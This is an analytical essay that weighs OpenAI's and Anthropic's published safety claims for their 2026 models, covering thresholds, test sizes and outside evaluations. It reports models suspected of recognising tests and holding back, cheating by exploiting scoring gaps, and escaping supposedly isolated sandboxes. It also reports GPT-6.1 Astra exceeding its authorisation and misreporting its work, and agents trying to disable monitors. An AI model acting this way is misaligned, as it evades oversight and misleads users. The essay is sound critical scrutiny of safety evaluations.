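OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's biological and chemical capabilities as High, which is below Critical. Outside testers disagreed about how much it had improved on GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of improvements and regressions, and two leading experts thought the model weak at devising threats. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back.

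A simpler explanation is that the testers measured different skills. In one of Sequitur's tests, the model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A model could get better at this without getting better at devising threats.

Some of the biological tests are also very small. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which the company calls exploratory, uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well a model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. Using unpublished results is a strength because the model is unlikely to have memorised them. But if a model judged 15 of the 21 hypotheses correctly, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 50% to 86%, so it might be excellent at this task or no better than chance.

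### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic writes that its internal measures for Opus 5.5 "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". To check this, an assessor would need to know how long an acceleration must last to count as sustained, and how fast the work would have gone without AI. The claim is also only about what Anthropic's measurements show, so poor measurements make it easier to support. If Anthropic estimated the acceleration as 1.9× but could be off by 1 in either direction, its measures would not show a doubling, but they would not rule one out either.

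Anthropic also says that external testing produced findings consistent with its verdict, but the executive summary does not name the tester. Consistent findings can still be weak evidence for a verdict.

The November claim about Mythos 5.2 is stronger. Anthropic believes that using this model internally "does not accelerate our aggregate AI R&D progress" enough to double it. In reply, thezvi cites METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. METR's estimate was for a later internal model, though he considers the two models reasonably close in ability. He also cites an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, for which 32 of 100 refits gave 2 or more.

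An interval that includes 2 does not support the claim that the factor is below 2, just as 85 successes on 100 tickets did not support Claim A. It does not refute the claim either. The commentary concludes that Anthropic must treat the threshold as crossed because Anthropic cannot rule out that it has been. This conclusion follows only if the developer has the burden of proof, which is a reasonable rule for a threshold meant to trigger precautions.

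By the same account, Anthropic announced the day after the release that it had met the threshold. The announcement was in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Both statements can be true, because the threshold applies where Anthropic would "observe or expect" enough acceleration, and the company based its decision on what it expects from future models. But someone who read only the system card would have thought that Anthropic had not met the threshold.

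Anthropic also warns in the S-1 that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, but this one directly concerns whether the lack of an acceleration in Anthropic's internal measures is a good reason to think there isn't one.

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was uncertain. METR's statement also includes results it attributes to Anthropic, such as the model solving a clear majority of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Including these results in the statement does not independently verify them.

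OpenAI reached the opposite verdict about a similar model, announcing that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The tests included finding out why experiments failed, writing faster programs for OpenAI's chips and speeding up the training of a small language model. Yet the research group Epoch found GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 about equal in general capability. The verdicts can differ because OpenAI tests what a model can do, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how much faster the whole company is moving. A customer who compared the two announcements without reading the definitions might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's model was much better at research.

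### A low risk of misalignment

Anthropic's broadest claim about Opus 5.5 is that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Misalignment means that a model acts on aims or tendencies its developers did not intend. Nobody can measure this risk directly. In its August risk report, Anthropic supports its conclusion with eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic has considered the threats adequately.

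Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It says that its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". It also says that its experience with adversarially designed training and its analysis of how it trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any one of these reasons supports, so it depends on them being at least partly independent. But they may share a weakness. If models behave well because they recognise tests, that would undermine the assessment of the current models and probably much of the experience with earlier ones.

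Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also accepts that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only how the argument had changed. It accepted that the model's greater abilities weakened several of the claims but judged that the conclusion had more support than it needed. In a commentary, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low but warns that if Anthropic dismisses each small change, it could keep relying on the argument after the argument has stopped being credible. Anthropic could reduce this danger by saying in advance which of the eight claims would have to fail for it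 to change its verdict.

METR reviewed the August argument in October, but only from Anthropic's internal report. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Frontier Design and METR tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. This shows that outsiders had access, but an assessor also needs to know what they tested and whether they agreed.

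OpenAI's main claim about GPT-6.2's alignment is that both versions "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations". That is reassuring only if GPT-6 Astra was well aligned. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI also acknowledged that monitoring Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about its behaviour than monitoring GPT-5.6's did (eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*).

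Outside evaluations take up about four of the roughly 50 pages on alignment and monitoring in the GPT-6 Astra card, which leaves little room for the methods and transcripts a reader would need to check them. The card also changed after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the change log that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone comparing a later model with Astra therefore has to check which version of the model and of each test OpenAI used.

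In independent tests across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated by exploiting gaps in the scoring 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*). The rate for the same Claude model was 11% on CheatBench and about 30% on peralice's test, so a customer cannot use any of these rates to predict how often it will cheat on her own tickets.

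### Claims that a model is dangerous

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This rating commits OpenAI to expensive safeguards, but it also advertises the model's power, so it is not purely an admission against the company's interest.

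The published numbers for GPT-6.2 Astra support part of the same claim. In an OpenAI test, the model exploited flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine in 53.5% of attempts, versus 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra (Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026)). These flaws had become public between June and August 2026, so the test measures exploitation better than discovery. The security firm Irregular also tested discovery, and the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems.

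But no model in Irregular's evaluation succeeded against a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. This does not refute OpenAI's claim, but if "well-protected" includes Irregular's hardest targets, nobody has yet shown that the claim is true of them.

AISI later spent five months building its hardest test to date, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

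The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts runs from about 76% to 100%. This measures how reliably the model can break into Zero Energy, not how many other networks it could enter. The simulated network had no cloud services, real users or security staff watching for attacks (UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*). The test also ran without OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better protected than many real ones, and AISI considers its results a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

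Anthropic's claim about Opus 5.5 is more reassuring: "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." Like the claim about the pace of research, it describes what Anthropic has seen. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. With its safeguards disabled, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them, and Mythos 5.2 later found 89.6%. These results show skill at finding known flaws, but not whether a model could invent a new kind of attack. Anthropic therefore needs other tests to support the claim, and should say what result would count as an indication.

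The table sets out the main claims.

| Claim | Conditions stated or missing | Evidence and numbers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 has CB-1 "but not CB-2 capabilities" | Covers novel weapons; the summary gives no score that would cross the threshold | Tests and expert judgement; Mythos 5.2 reports scored at most 3 out of 10 for feasibility | The summary names nobody |
| Anthropic's measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" | The summary does not define "sustained" | Internal measures and judgement; later estimates of 1.88 and about 1.9 | An unnamed tester's findings were consistent; METR later thought it plausible that other models had crossed the early warning threshold |
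| For Opus 5.5, the risk from misalignment "is low" | The summary gives no number for "low" | Judgement, supported by eight claims | METR reviewed the August argument from an internal report |
| "We see no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities | Limited to what Anthropic has seen | Tests, including 81.3% of known flaws rediscovered | The summary names nobody |
| GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity | Needs the right tools and access; "well-protected" is open to interpretation | Tests; 31.5% success in exploiting browser flaws | AISI supported it on one simulated network |
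| GPT-6.2 Astra is High, not Critical, for biology and chemistry | Depends on OpenAI's definitions of the levels | Tests and expert judgement | Sequitur, SecureBio and two experts differed about its progress |
| GPT-6.2 Astra is High for self-improvement | Concerns ability, not the company's pace | Five tests and judgement | thezvi describes only OpenAI's tests |
| GPT-6.2 "performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations" | Depends on how well aligned GPT-6 Astra was | Tests | Gray Swan measured cheating, at 0.8%; AISI and Apollo Research tested the earlier model |

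None of these claims rests on formal proof. The models have helped to write proofs, but only of mathematical results. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A research version of Claude helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities say they have formally verified. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out that the verification confirms the mathematics and not the safety of the model.

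Every claim in the table needs expert judgement, at least to decide what a test score means for a threshold. The misalignment claim depends on it most. Developers still do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In a paper published on 13 November, Anthropic argues that common methods such as single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, where a user can change the context over a long conversation.

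In a harsher criticism, thezvi writes that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold, though he adds that this usually leads to good decisions. He has no inside access, so he cannot show that Anthropic's judgements are wrong, but anyone can check his complaint that the thresholds lack clear triggers.

### When isolated tests were not isolated

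Developers often test dangerous abilities in environments they believe are cut off from the outside world. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which the environments were not cut off. OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). On 20 September, an agent in a training run that OpenAI had meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the incident after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

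Isolation was an environmental assumption, like the one about landing gear at Warsaw. While developers believed that tests were isolated, they could conclude that a model's actions during a test would harm nobody outside it. The incidents refuted that conclusion. They also cast doubt on scores from any test in which a model could get outside help, because those scores might partly measure the help.

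Anthropic also changed its verdict on misalignment. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable general-access model, as "very low". By September, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", which it attributed in the card for Mythos 5.1 to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its verdict in response to evidence, but without numbers, a reader cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

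The incidents did not undermine every claim. They provide little evidence about whether a model can help make a novel weapon, and they strengthen the case that some models are highly capable in cybersecurity.

By early September OpenAI had introduced stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies and monitoring for GPT-6 Astra because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. It later built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models' activity and can stop them. In October it described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to disable the monitors.

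Anthropic tightened its rules for evaluations, temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, and postponed a stage of training to strengthen security. It also tests whether models escape a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). The test has more than 1,800 scenarios, and in most of them a model can complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5 escaped in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

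The fall is far too large to be due to chance, but it may overstate the improvement, because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside tests and research on the models' internals.

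Better isolation would help whether or not the models' good behaviour is genuine. It is also better suited to proof than anything in the table, for the same reason as Claim B, though someone would again have to test whether the model had another way out.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it had shelved the model after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it reported its work to users (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

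In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra continued a task without asking for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. But it had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it work through obstacles. A score that counted only completed tasks could therefore have made the model look like a clear improvement.

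This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can affect its decisions, because cancelling a launch is expensive and the company announced the cancellation shortly before its developer conference. But it is not an independent check of the tests, and it does not show how many faults OpenAI accepted in other models. OpenAI said it would investigate why the model had become worse in these respects. In an 18 November document, it described the decision as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

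By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2. Infobae reports that both GPT-6.2 models leave out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra when describing their work, and that OpenAI is investigating why. In early tests they were also less resistant to attempts to bypass their rules, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse to do. The omissions resemble one of the two problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

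They may be rarer or less serious in GPT-6.2, which may also stay within its authorised limits much better. But Jain's published remarks give no figure for the required standard, so customers cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard. They could if OpenAI had set a limit before testing, for instance that a model may omit a known obstacle from at most 2% of its reports, and had then published the rate for both models.
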